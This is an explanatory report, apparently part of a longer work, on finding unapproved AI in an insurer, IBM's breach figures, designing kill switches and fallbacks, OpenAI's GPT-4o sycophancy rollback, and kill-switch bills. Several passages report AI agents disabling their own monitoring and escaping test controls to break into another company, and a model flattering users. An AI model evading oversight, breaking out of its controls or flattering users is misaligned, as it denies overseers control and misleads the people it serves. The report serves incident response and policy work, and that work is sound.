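An endpoint scan examines the devices people use, such as laptops. Siposova and Suisa list the traces OpenClaw leaves on them: its folder, saved passwords and keys, records of past sessions, and a process with its name. While active, it also listens on port 18789, a numbered channel through which other programs can reach it. A single scan finds copies already installed, and continuous monitoring can raise an alarm when someone starts a new one.

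A scan for only OpenClaw's current name could miss copies installed before the agent was renamed, so CrowdStrike's removal tool looks for a `.clawdbot` folder as well as `.openclaw`. CrowdStrike also scans the internet for copies that anyone can reach, and has found a growing number, many using unencrypted connections.

Endpoint scans miss personal phones, contractors' laptops and any computer without the scanning software. A scan for installed programs won't find a chatbot in a browser tab. It may also miss browser extensions, which are small programs that add functions to a browser and can often read the pages the user opens. Akamai (2026), another security vendor, counts extensions among the main ways that unrecorded AI exposes company data.

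Removal can also destroy evidence. CrowdStrike's tool deletes the whole `.openclaw` folder, where Siposova and Suisa say the agent keeps its session records. If the insurer removes every installation automatically, its responder may never learn which files the agent read or what it sent. The responder should copy those records before removal. Deleting the program doesn't cancel its keys, so someone has to do that separately.

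Employees also build AI into the company's own programs. Engineers can find this by searching the stored code for the names of AI libraries such as LiteLLM, the web addresses of model suppliers, and text in the format of a supplier's API keys. A match shows which file contains the text and usually who wrote it. If the search finds a real key, the engineers should replace it whether or not the AI is approved.

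A code search can't reach scripts on an analyst's laptop or automations that staff build in a web tool without writing code. It may also miss a program that calls the model through an internal service with an uninformative name. It will also find old experiments that nobody runs any more, so someone needs to ask the author of each match whether the code is still in use.

### Asking the staff

A survey can find AI use that none of these records show, such as a claims handler who photographs letters with a personal phone and has a chatbot summarize them. It can also provide the tool's purpose and owner for its inventory entry.

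People may not answer if they fear discipline, so the insurer might promise not to discipline anyone for having used a tool they report by the end of the month. The promise should come from someone with the power to keep it. The insurer can't also promise to keep the reports secret, because a reported tool may have received customers' data, and the insurer may then have to tell the customers or a regulator, as Community Bank did.

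Survey answers depend on the wording too. An employee who would say no to "Do you use unapproved AI?" may readily answer "Which tools help you write, summarize, translate or program?" The second question also turns up AI features that people don't think of as AI. A survey will still miss use by staff who distrust the amnesty, tools that former employees left running, and AI that employees don't know they are using.

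### Estimating what is still hidden

The insurer now has a list of tools but does not know how many remain hidden. The overlap between two separate searches can give a rough estimate. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the web logs find 60 tools, the survey finds 40, and 20 of these are the same. The insurer knows of 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 tools. The logs had already found 20 of the survey's 40, or half. If the logs find half of all tools, and they found 60, there should be about 120:

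total ≈ (60 × 40) ÷ 20 = 120

About 40 tools would therefore still be hidden. With numbers this small, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 90 to 150.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a tool in the survey is no more or less likely than any other to appear in the logs. That is rarely true. A popular chatbot will probably turn up in both, while a tool that one analyst uses twice a month may turn up in neither. Suppose there are really 160 tools, a quarter of them popular:

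| | Popular | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Found by logs | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Found by survey | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by both | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Found by neither | 5 | 75 | 80 |

The insurer would see the same 60, 40 and 20 as before and would again estimate 120. But there would really be 80 hidden tools, twice the 40 implied by that estimate, and nearly all of them would be obscure. Popular tools make the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and since the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

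Two other errors can make the estimate too high. The survey may be best at finding tools on personal phones, which the logs don't cover, so the overlap would be smaller than expected by chance. Staff may also write "Clawdbot" where the logs have openclaw.ai, and whoever compares the lists may miss the match. If the true overlap were 25, the estimate would fall to 96. Careful matching can fix the second error. The extra overlap caused by popular tools is harder to remove, so an insurer that has matched its lists well should probably treat 120 as a minimum.

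A third source offers a partial check. Of 30 tools found in the expense records, about 10 should be new if the total is 120, and about 15 if it is 160. No version of the calculation counts tools that none of the sources could find, such as a summary feature that is logged as ordinary meeting software and that staff and accountants don't recognize as AI. The calculation also doesn't identify the hidden tools. The insurer can use the estimate to decide whether to keep looking and to stop managers from telling responders that the list is complete.

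### IBM's studies of data breaches

The shadow AI figures that journalists quote most come from IBM's annual study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organizations that have had a breach, and IBM funds, analyses and publishes the research. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first in the series to cover shadow AI, which it defined as the use of AI without the employer's approval or oversight. IBM's own summary, Kessem's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), describes it more narrowly as workers downloading or using unapproved internet-based tools, which would leave out a model running on a laptop.

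| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Organizations | 600 | 602 |
| Interviews | 3,470 | 3,558 |
| Reported an incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Share of those incidents that compromised data | 44% | 49% |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost where shadow AI was involved | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |

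IBM (2026) confirms the sample and dates for the second column, and ComplexDiscovery supplies the rest of its detail.

News reports differ on what the 43% is a percentage of. Callahan (2026), in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, writes that shadow AI accounts for 43% of all security breaches. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) calls it a share of security incidents, and ComplexDiscovery calls it a share of the sample.

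For IBM's 2025 report, Ponemon asked each organization whether it had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. Of the organizations in the study, 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure. The 43% is almost certainly the share that said yes to the same question a year later, since Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) and others compare it directly with the 20%. It comes to about 259 of the 602 organizations.

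IBM probably caused some of the confusion by also writing that shadow AI accounted for 20% of breaches. With roughly one breach per organization, the share of organizations and the share of breaches are similar numbers. But an organization that had fifty incidents, one of them involving shadow AI, would answer yes, so 43% can't be the share of all incidents. The question also doesn't establish that shadow AI caused the breach under study. IBM (2025) went beyond its data when it announced that one in five organizations had reported a breach "due to" shadow AI.

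Many of these incidents did not expose data. Multiplying the shares in the table suggests that shadow AI led to compromised data at about 9% of the organizations in 2025 and 21% in 2026, compared with 20% and 43% for all such incidents. The 2026 figure is still more than twice the 2025 figure.

IBM's most quoted cost figure for 2025 is $670,000, the difference in breach costs between organizations with a high level of shadow AI and those with little or none. Kessem wrongly describes it as an addition to the average cost of a breach. Breaches involving shadow AI cost about $190,000 more than the average in 2025 and $400,000 more in 2026. These gaps could arise because companies that fail to control AI are careless about security in general. IBM blames slower detection for part of the 2025 difference, but organizations took 247 days to identify and contain a breach involving shadow AI, only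 slightly longer than the 241 days for all breaches.

Every organization in both studies had suffered a breach, so the studies can't show how common shadow AI incidents are among companies in general, or whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. Ponemon chose the organizations by judgement rather than at random, and chose different ones each year. IBM also sells products for finding and controlling AI, and advertises some of them beneath its account of the findings in *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). This doesn't make the numbers false, but it is a reason not to quote 43% as a figure for businesses in general.

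The rise itself most likely reflects a real increase in incidents, and partly publicity that taught managers the term. A different sample could account for a few percentage points, but hardly for 23. Better detection also seems an unlikely explanation, because fewer companies appear to be looking. In the 2025 report, 34% of organizations with an AI policy regularly audited for unapproved AI, and the comparable figure was 29% in 2026.

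Figures on workers come from different sources and point the same way, but those sources are hardly more independent. Siposova and Suisa cite a November 2025 survey by IBM and the polling firm Censuswide, in which 80% of employees at organizations with 500 or more staff used AI tools their employer had not approved. Verizon, which also sells security services, found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, approved or not, and that 67% of those users did so through non-company accounts, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026).

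If the 67% applies to regular users, about 30% of employees regularly use AI through a personal account on a work device. Occasional use and personal phones would explain some of the gap between 30% and 80%, but the survey's 80% still looks high. Even 30% would be about 300 people at a company of 1,000, far too many to treat as a few rule-breakers.

### Bans and approved alternatives

A ban is the quickest response, and it can work against a specific program. The insurer can forbid OpenClaw on work computers, scan for it daily and remove it. This is reasonable for an agent that can read everything on a claims handler's laptop and takes instructions from strangers' emails.

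A ban on AI in general is much harder to enforce, because employees can also use chatbots on their phones. Siposova and Suisa argue that employees adopt these tools because they help them work, and that blocking them only moves the use out of the security team's sight. They offer no measurements, and Lasso has an interest in that conclusion because it makes its money from discovery. Still, a general ban would certainly make the survey less reliable, since employees who use AI would have to admit breaking the ban to answer honestly.

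The alternative is to give staff an approved tool good enough that they stop looking for others. This would help a responder greatly, because the insurer would have logs of what staff sent, a contract with the supplier, and an administrator who can close an account. Verizon's figures suggest that many people would have to change their habits, but don't show how many of them already had a company account and ignored it.

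Samsung's engineers disclosed source code through a tool they were allowed to use, so approving a tool doesn't guarantee that staff will use it safely. Approval makes a leak easier to trace, but staff still need to know what they may not paste. The insurer would probably do best to provide an approved chatbot, ban the few agents whose access it can't limit, and decide requests for anything else within about a week, because people will install a tool without waiting if a decision takes three months.

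### Privacy of the staff

All of these searches except the survey involve some monitoring of employees. A full web log can reveal that someone is ill, looking for another job or talking to a union. The logs of an AI service are even more personal, because people ask chatbots about their marriages and their health, sometimes on work laptops.

Finding tools requires much less than this. The insurer can compare web logs with a list of AI services, discard every other address, and count users by department without names. It needs a name only when a tool looks risky enough to warrant a conversation. An endpoint scan can check whether an `.openclaw` folder exists without opening it. This matters because the folder may hold the login for the employee's personal WhatsApp account, which would give access to messages from friends and family who never agreed to be monitored.

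During an incident, such as an agent sending customers' claims to a stranger, the responder has to open the session records, including private messages. The insurer should decide in advance who may authorize that, limit the search to the relevant days, and tell staff about the rule when it offers the amnesty. Secret monitoring might catch a few more tools in the first month, but once staff found out, they would switch to AI tools on their phones and stop answering the survey. The insurer would then lose its only way to learn about tools that its logs and scans can't detect.

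## Building shutoff into AI services, 2023 to 2026

Fixing a fault in an AI service often doesn't require switching off the whole service. In September 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which sorts the steps AI developers could prepare in advance into five groups. The first four cover smaller steps, and the last is full shutdown.

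### Restrictions short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. The same restrictions also suit ordinary faults, such as the hypothetical insurer's claims assistant giving wrong answers about burst pipes.

| Group | What a developer can do | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or admit only those on an approved list | Let only claims staff use the assistant |
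| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Cap conversations at the number staff can check |
| Capabilities and features | Filter output; limit how much text the model can consider | Hold back any reply that refuses cover |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes uses; cut off tools such as web browsing | Stop the assistant from opening claims |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it | Show everyone the web form |

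The restriction has to suit the fault. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. This makes it practical to run agents continuously, and some people use them to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. That works because the agents were dangerous mainly in large numbers. A similar limit would do little for the insurer unless staff checked the replies, because the remaining replies would be just as wrong.

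The company in the scenario can make exceptions quickly because it already has a list of customers who rely on the model for safety. In another scenario, though, a company cuts off even its approved customers because attackers might break into their accounts.

Developers were slow to publish plans of this kind. Tech Policy Press (2024) found fifteen months later that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still contained no detailed plans for handling incidents after a model's release. The companies may have had private plans, but their customers could not prepare for restrictions the companies had not disclosed.

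### Flags and fallbacks

A deployer controls less than a developer does, but it can build most of its own shutoff capability, starting with feature flags. The insurer needs several flags because a single one could only shut off the whole assistant.

| Flag for | What the insurer can turn off | A fault it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| A feature | Coverage answers | Wrong answers about burst pipes |
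| A model | The hosted model, in every system that uses it | A bad update by the supplier |
| A tool | Opening claims | The assistant opens each claim twice |
| A customer group | The assistant, for landlords only | Errors in one type of policy |

The flag for the hosted model belongs in the gateway to the supplier, so that no system can bypass it.

Four flags allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024, far more than anyone will test. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends standard fallback modes, and the insurer could define three: no coverage answers, no AI in the claims process, and no AI anywhere. A responder could then choose a mode that engineers had already tested instead of working out which flags to combine during an incident.

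Each mode needs a fallback with enough capacity. Without the classifier, the insurer's staff have to sort 600 claims a day by hand. If each claim takes four minutes, that is 40 hours a day, or full-time work for five people. If only two people are free, they will sort 240 claims a day and the backlog will grow by 360. The insurer could train three more people, or decide in advance which claims can wait.

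A fallback also has to work without the part that failed. The insurer might send customers to its call centre, but the staff search the same documents, including the expired policy, and could give the same wrong answer. A second hosted model from the same supplier is also a poor fallback, since an outage at the supplier may stop both.

### An earlier version that still works

Rollback depends on a stored version, and the insurer can store the old prompt, classifier and a copy of the document store, but not the hosted model. Release 37 of the assistant will therefore stop working on the day the supplier retires the model version it uses. An old release can also fail because a key has expired or the format of the claims database has changed. The insurer could detect these failures by running its standard test questions on the previous release once a week.

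An earlier version of a model may have the same fault, so O'Brien and colleagues include the option of withdrawing one or more previous versions when a developer can't tell whether going back to them would help.

If an AI assistant keeps notes from earlier conversations, a false statement or an attacker's instruction can remain in them after engineers roll back the software. The Coalition for Secure AI advises resetting the memory of such systems, and quarantining the data source when a system relies on retrieved documents.

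### Stopping agents and keeping the evidence

The most dependable way to shut off an agent is often to cut off its accounts. An agent that has lost its payment account can't pay anyone, whatever its model produces, so the insurer has to be able to cancel that account quickly. Some access tokens stay valid until they expire, even after an administrator withdraws permission, so the agent's tokens should expire within minutes.

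AI agents have interfered with the systems that monitor them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), so the shutoff switch must lie outside an agent's permissions. The agent's accounts should not be able to change flags, issue keys or edit logs. Hemingway (2026), in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, also advises keeping the control outside the agent's reasoning. A line in the system prompt telling the agent to stop on request would not meet this requirement, because it works only if the model follows it.

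Someone may stop an agent halfway through a task, for example when the assistant has opened a claim but not yet attached the customer's photographs. Saul described Amazon customers who corrupted data by stopping agents in a hurry. A better switch first blocks new tasks, gives current ones a few seconds to finish, then stops any still running and lists them for staff.

Shutting down can also erase evidence, because restarting a program clears whatever it held only in memory. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies of the system, including the model's weights and the document store, before containment. People forget to do this in an emergency, so the switch should automatically save the current flags, prompt, model version and recent logs. If saving takes longer than a set limit, such as ten seconds, the shutdown should go ahead anyway.

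### Failing open and failing closed

Shutoff controls can break too. Suppose the insurer adds a program that compares every refusal with the current policy before the customer sees it. If that program crashes, the assistant can fail open, sending refusals unchecked, or fail closed, holding all refusals until someone repairs the program.

The better choice depends on which mistake does more harm and on whether there is a fallback. Coverage answers should fail closed, for the same reason that their flag should default to "off". Quick payments should also fail closed, since money is hard to recover. The assistant also gives out an emergency plumber's phone number. This function should fail open, because the number rarely changes and a customer with water coming through the ceiling needs it at once.

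If a checker fails open, attackers can crash it to get their text through, and if it fails closed, they can crash it to take the service down. A single default for the whole assistant will therefore be wrong for some functions. The inventory entry for each function should record its setting and the reason for it.

### Where the minutes go

A simple calculation helps to show which preparations are worth the most:

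harmful outputs = requests per second × harmful share × seconds until the harm stops

The time in the last term has three parts: detecting the problem, deciding what to do, and switching the service off. Suppose a service handles 200 requests a second and 0.5% of its replies are harmful, which is one harmful reply every second. If detection takes 30 minutes, the decision takes 20 and the shutoff takes 1, the service produces 3,060 harmful replies in those 51 minutes.

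| Preparation | Detect | Decide | Switch | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 30 min | 20 min | 1 min | 3,060 |
| A faster switch | 30 min | 20 min | 1 second | 3,001 |
| Authority granted in advance | 30 min | 2 min | 1 min | 1,980 |
| Faster detection | 10 min | 20 min | 1 min | 1,860 |

Letting someone shut off the service without a meeting prevents 1,080 harmful replies and needs no new software. Making the switch work in a second instead of a minute prevents only 59, though engineers may be tempted to work on it because it is the part they can build alone. Saving evidence has a time limit for the same reason, since a five-minute backup before the shutdown would add 300 harmful replies.

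Partial restrictions help while people are still deciding whether to shut a service down. Suppose the responder can apply a filter within a minute of detection, and it blocks 80% of the harmful replies. The service produces 1,860 harmful replies before the filter takes effect and another 240 during the remaining 20 minutes, or 2,100 in all. That is nearly as good as if the responder had authority to shut the service down, and managers may be much more willing to authorize a filter.

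The calculation assumes that the harmful share stays constant and that all harmful replies are equally bad. It also measures time from when the harm begins, which responders usually learn only afterwards.

AI services are particularly weak at detecting incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Users were often the ones who noticed when a model's answers were bad. Mitigation took about 70% longer on average, though Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish the actual times. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which probably accounts for part of the difference, and many of their monitors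 were adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service.

The same study supports preparing a rollback. Faulty code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, but engineers fixed only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. Because time was short, they preferred quick measures such as rolling back to an earlier version, which can work before anyone has found the bug.

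### Who may act without asking

Many organizations have not decided how they would stop an AI system. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 of them for its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). When asked how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% believed their organization could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Some of those who did not know may work in offices that would not be responsible for a shutdown. Still, 39% of respondents did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting AI down or overriding it.

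O'Brien and colleagues leave the division of authority to each developer but suggest a model from manufacturing. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull the Andon cord to trigger a pause. Amazon similarly let its customer service agents withdraw a product after reports of defects, without first having to convince a manager.

That suits narrow restrictions, which do little damage if someone applies them by mistake. The insurer could authorize more people to take small steps than large ones.

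| Action | Who may take it without asking |
|---|---|
| Turn off coverage answers | Any call-centre supervisor or the engineer on duty |
| Cancel the payment account | The engineer on duty or the finance manager |
| Turn off the whole assistant | The head of claims or the risk analyst |
| Turn anything back on | The head of claims and the risk analyst together |

The last row requires two people because a restart is rarely as urgent as a shutdown. A supervisor who turns off coverage answers because of a false alarm should not be penalized, or other supervisors will wait for permission before turning them off.

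Other companies control some of the measures that might help the insurer. Its bank can block payments, and its supplier can cancel a key. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, recommend finding the least disruptive measure that will halt an incident, then asking who controls it, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The insurer can write down most of those answers beforehand, including the bank's night-time phone number.

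O'Brien and colleagues suggest automating decisions that people would make too slowly, provided the thresholds are clear. One of their scenarios shows how hard those thresholds are to set. Between one and two in the morning, a model begins giving unrelated answers to 15% of requests, and the share rises to 30% over the next hour. An automatic limit cuts off most customers when they mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. But customers see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because the rest go straight into other software. If the limit counts complaints as a share of all responses, then even if customers marked every bad answer they saw, complaints would start at about 1.5% and reach 3% only when 30% of the answers were bad.

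In this invented scenario, the security team concludes by five in the morning that someone is tampering with requests. The team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down completely without waking the chief executive or the head of security. Any service that runs at night needs a plan that gives someone on the night shift the authority to do the same.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

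In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, because people often approve of replies that agree with them.

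Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI chose the measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

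| April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Watched usage and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The sycophantic version was therefore in full use for about two days before OpenAI began restraining it, and for part of the next two days during the rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies that were harmful, so outsiders cannot calculate how many there were.

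Detection took the most time, as in the calculation above, but switching back was slow too. OpenAI still had the earlier version and moved users back to it over the course of a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Part of the reason may be that a model this widely used has to be running on many machines before it can take over. A deployer that has timed only its flags could badly underestimate how long such a rollback would take.

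The change to the system prompt was the most useful improvised measure. It took effect before the full rollback, and OpenAI says it removed much of the harm but gives no figures. In the terms of *Deployment corrections*, it was a restriction on the model's behaviour that gave OpenAI time for a more complete remedy.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good outage report, except that the fault was in the AI's personality. ChatGPT had stayed up, so monitoring only for failed requests would not have caught the problem. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. If testers' judgement had been enough to block the April release, OpenAI would not have needed to roll it back.

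### The harm of switching off

A responder who can shut down a service in seconds can also cause harm that quickly. In the busy service above, a complete shutdown stops 199 harmless replies for every harmful one, so it is justified only if one harmful reply does more damage than 199 people losing the service.

Narrow flags and good fallbacks improve that ratio. Suppose all the harmful replies are about coverage, and coverage questions make up a tenth of requests. Turning off only those answers stops 19 harmless replies for every harmful one. If each of those 19 customers spends ten extra minutes on a web form, they lose a little over three hours in total, while one person avoids being wrongly refused thousands of dollars. Most people would turn the answers off, and might do so even if the alarm had only a one-in-four chance of being right, which would mean losing 79 harmless replies for each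 harmful one prevented.

The balance is different where people depend on the service for their safety. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries, and they recommend that developers and these customers agree on backup systems in advance. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, makes the similar point that a shutdown could disrupt the daily work of ordinary companies. Where safety is at stake, a tested fallback matters more than a fast switch, though delay is also dangerous when, for example, a hospital relies on a faulty model.

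Developers also have commercial reasons to delay withdrawing a model. They may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and the pressure to keep the model running grows as more businesses build on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues propose contracts that allow the developer to restrict a model in an emergency and require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback. They also suggest exempting such emergencies from availability guarantees, so that developers don't restore a dangerous model too soon to avoid penalties.

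Under a clause like that, the insurer's supplier could withdraw the hosted model without asking. The insurer therefore needs the web form and the extra claims handlers even if it never expects to shut the model off itself, and it should ask for as much notice as the supplier can give. Its classifier, by contrast, uses an open-weight model stored on the insurer's own server. The publisher can't recall that copy, so if the model turns out to be dangerous, only the insurer can turn it off.

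## Laws and bills on AI kill switches, 2024 to 2026

A company that runs AI can usually decide whether to build a way to switch it off. Legislators have proposed making this compulsory for the developers of the largest models, and some proposals would also let a government official order a shutdown. The idea first became law in Europe in 2024, but most of the proposals came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

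### Early attempts in 2024

The European Union's AI Act includes a modest shutoff requirement. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk uses include hiring and pricing life and health insurance, but probably not an assistant for home-insurance claims. The EU has postponed the article's start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

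In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The promise was voluntary and did not require a control for stopping a model already in use, although newspapers called it a kill switch.

California came closer to a binding rule with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or derivative under the developer's control.

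Wiener's amendment limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Open-source programmers had objected to an earlier draft because developers who publish a model's weights cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so requiring them to do so would in effect have banned open release. The amendment addressed that objection but left no way to shut down the downloaded copies.

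The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The AI safety law he signed a year later has no shutdown clause.

### June and July 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government showed that it could already get a model shut down. The Commerce Department used export control law, which Congress did not write for this purpose, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users and had no narrower control that would satisfy the order, so in practice the models were shut down worldwide, including for Americans, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI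 Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped the controls around a test, worked together and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Within weeks, members of Congress cited the incident as a reason to require kill switches by law.

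### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would make the rules and give the orders through the director of CISA.

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill only if it meets all three of these conditions:

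- It operates such a system, or one that incorporates it.
- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The hypothetical insurer would have no duties, but the supplier of its hosted model probably would. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

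The revenue test could exempt the newest models, even though their developers have had the least time to learn how they behave. A model released in November may have earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so it could be exempt if officials applied the test to each model separately. A model that a company uses only internally might also be exempt. The Secretary could count all of a company's large models together, but the bill does not clearly require this.

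A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning the running of a trained model to produce output
- end users' access
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the bill as requiring the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. However, throttling is not one of the four abilities the bill requires. It is in a set of graded measures that the Secretary only has to consider requiring: slowing the system or limiting its users or computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this set a framework of deployment corrections, the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023.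 Unless the Secretary required the last measure, companies would need a kill switch but would not need to be able to move work to a backup or an earlier version.

### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- **Interference:** sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
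- **Serious harm:** conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- **Concealment:** the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control:** the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Serious harm is the only ground for an order that requires someone to have been hurt, so the Secretary could often act early. But the definition of loss of control is very broad. For example, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o arguably pursued users' approval, which OpenAI had not intended. That could arguably allow the Secretary to issue an order, though the order would have to be proportionate, and a flattering chatbot would hardly justify a shutdown.

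None of the four counts if it happens in structured testing. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that even the attack on Hugging Face was exempt, because the agents began in a test environment. The exemption probably ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it.

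The bill applies less clearly to the Anthropic case. The Commerce Department acted because of what Anthropic's models could do, and having a dangerous ability is not a covered incident. If someone used the models to cause $100 million of damage, the Secretary could probably act, but only after the damage had occurred. Rep. Ted Lieu's office still presents the bill as a solution to both events and complains that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

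A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data a running system produces about its operation). This requirement is probably the most useful provision for investigators, since a company could otherwise comply by deleting the model. The company would also have to notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The government would then check compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and report to Congress.

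The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during that time, so a company could be under a mistaken order for a week before getting a reply. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no time limit for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

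Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which include the duty to obey an order. A company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not defy an order for long. One with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could in theory pay the $20 million fine and keep running. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

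A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore avoid a fine by repairing it afterwards, and the bill itself does not require the company to test the switch beforehand.

### Why downloaded open-weight models escape

The bill assumes that a company with high revenue controls the running model, which is often untrue of open-weight models. For example, a developer could spend $200 million on computing power to train one and let anyone download it. The developer would not control the copies that other people run.

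| Who runs or supplies the model | Does the bill apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, selling hosted access for $2 billion a year | Yes | It meets all three conditions |
| A cloud company, selling access to its own copy for $600 million a year | Yes | It need not have developed the model |
| A publisher that only offers the file for download | Probably not | It hosts no running model and may earn little from it |
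| The insurer, on its own server | No | It sells nobody access and earns far less than $500 million from the model |
| A hobbyist at home | No | Personal use is exempt |

When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights, and could extend the law to those who publish them. But publishers couldn't shut down copies running on other people's computers, even if the law required it.

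Switching off a model on someone else's machine requires remote access to that machine. NEPIC, a British industry group, points out that the user could tamper with the device to block the command. An open-weight model can also run without an internet connection, in which case the command cannot reach it. If the publisher built a switch into the program supplied with the weights, the user could avoid it by loading the weights into a different program.

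Controls in the chips might reach some of these copies. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid licence. Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reports a similar suggestion from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that a chip in a data centre should stop unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute.

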